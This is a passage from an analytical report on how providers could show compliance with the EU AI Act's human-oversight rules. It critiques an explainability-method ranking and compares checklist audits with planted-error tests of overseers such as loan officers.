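| Covers the model's full reasons | 0.75 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Stability | 1 | 4 | 0.8 |
| Resistance to manipulation | 1 | 4 | 0.8 |

The first three rows form the faithfulness group, which scores 2.2 divided by 2.5, or 0.88. The other two rows score 0.80, and the average of the two groups is 0.84. The weight of 0.75 in the third row is inferred from the published result, because the paper describes that requirement only as "reasonable".

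The ratings are judgements that Sovrano and colleagues reached by asking ChatGPT for initial ratings, reviewing them against the literature and changing all of them. They warn that the results are not proof of compliance and are meaningful only in comparison with the other methods on the list. The decimals make the ranking look more exact than it is.

Several of SHAP's ratings are open to challenge. It received a 4 for stability because its values are usually stable for a fixed model and input, but the definition concerns similar inputs, and Günther and colleagues found very similar patients with SHAP values of opposite sign. They also cite work showing that developers can manipulate SHAP. If both robustness ratings fell from 4 to 2, SHAP's score would drop to 0.64, below the present scores of RuleSHAP and PDP. Sovrano and colleagues varied the legal weights by up to 0.2 without changing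 the ranking, but they did not vary the ratings, which are less certain than the weights.

The choice of properties is a more serious problem for point (c). The scores for Articles 13 and 14 give no weight to simplicity, so a method scores the same whether or not a loan officer can understand it. PDP comes third although it shows averages and does not explain why one applicant got a high score, which the officer has to judge. DiCE, a program that generates counterfactuals, would get only 0.61 by the same formula, mainly because it can return different counterfactuals each time. Yet a counterfactual that the software has checked by rerunning the model would correct the booking error in the loan example, but SHAP would not.

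The ranking is most useful for the technical file, where specialists need to compare methods. Sovrano and colleagues suggest keeping SHAP there and showing users simpler rules or trees, which is sensible if the provider checks that the rules or trees match the model. The ranking omits uncertainty estimates and interpretable models that make the decision directly, so a provider that consults only the ranking would not consider them.

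### Checklists and tests with overseers

All of these proposals cover only the tool, but point (c) concerns the person who uses it, so an authority also needs a way to check whether that person interprets outputs correctly. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025), a position paper without new data, compares two ways to do this.

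An auditor with a checklist would check, for example, that the overseer has been told about automation bias and adequately trained, and that there is a stop button. Such an audit is cheap, and two auditors would usually agree. But a loan officer's case can pass every item even if the officer still makes the mistake of subtracting 25 from 50. Langer and colleagues also point out that the list could be extended indefinitely, for example with items on the overseer's skills or the maximum length of a shift.

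Testers could instead have overseers work with the system for a set time, and record whether the overseers notice wrong outputs and override them. A provider could also compare several displays this way. Langer and colleagues think such tests may take too many resources, because they require specialists in psychology or human-computer interaction and the results may not transfer from one workplace to another. They suggest starting with a checklist and testing people where the checklist gives no clear answer.

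This order has a weakness. A checklist for point (c) will often give a clear but wrong answer, because a provider can have a legend, a manual and a course while overseers still misread the output. It would be better to choose the method by risk. Where overseers can check the output against something else, as a teacher can with an essay, a checklist and a small trial may be enough. Where they have only the score and the tool, the provider should test people before selling the system.

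Some of the tests are easier to run than Langer and colleagues suggest, because the provider can get the right answers from the model. A provider can show twenty loan officers the SHAP chart and ask what the predicted risk would be without the late payments. If rerunning the model without them gives 10 per cent, an officer who answers 25 has misread the chart. This takes an afternoon and needs no data on which borrowers later repaid. The same method can test whether users understand the meaning of a score, the range of a counterfactual and the width of an interval.

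Such a quiz is not enough, because the people who best predicted the apartment model's prices were worse at correcting its mistake. The provider also needs to compare how well two groups of overseers, one with the tool and one without, catch planted errors, as in the test suggested for counterfactuals. Smaller effects require larger groups. If the tool raises the share of wrong outputs that overseers catch from 50 to 70 per cent, about 90 wrong outputs per group are usually enough to show this. Twenty officials, split between the groups, could supply them by judging 50 cases each, ten of them with wrong outputs. Detecting the harm in the earlier benefits example, where a chart lowered the share from 60 to 50 per cent, would take almost 400 wrong outputs per group, and so about 80 officials in total. Both figures assume that all judgements are independent. Because each official judges many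 cases, the real numbers would be somewhat higher.

That is a lot for a small company but not for a provider that sells to hundreds of banks. Small providers could share the cost by testing a common display for similar systems, although a result for one model would not automatically hold for another. Overseers in a test also expect errors and are probably more alert than usual, so the results are likely to overstate how well the tool works. Testers can plant errors only where the right answer is known. This is easy for a family's income, but Langer and colleagues note that several definitions of fairness cannot all hold at once, so people could dispute whether any planted example of unfairness was an error.

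A standard could require test results without prescribing one test for every sector. The quality management draft distinguishes verification, which confirms that a system meets specified requirements, from validation, which also confirms that the requirements are adequate for the intended purpose. For example, checking that a heat map appears on the screen is verification, while showing that doctors who see it reject more wrong suggestions is validation. CEN-CENELEC also lists testing under real-world conditions among the ways to evaluate measures that protect fundamental rights.

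Langer and colleagues leave open how often providers should repeat the tests. A new model version, a changed display or a different group of overseers seems a good reason to repeat them. A deployer could also plant a few known errors in the normal workflow each month, provided that someone corrects them before they affect anyone, and tell the provider if overseers start catching a smaller share of them.
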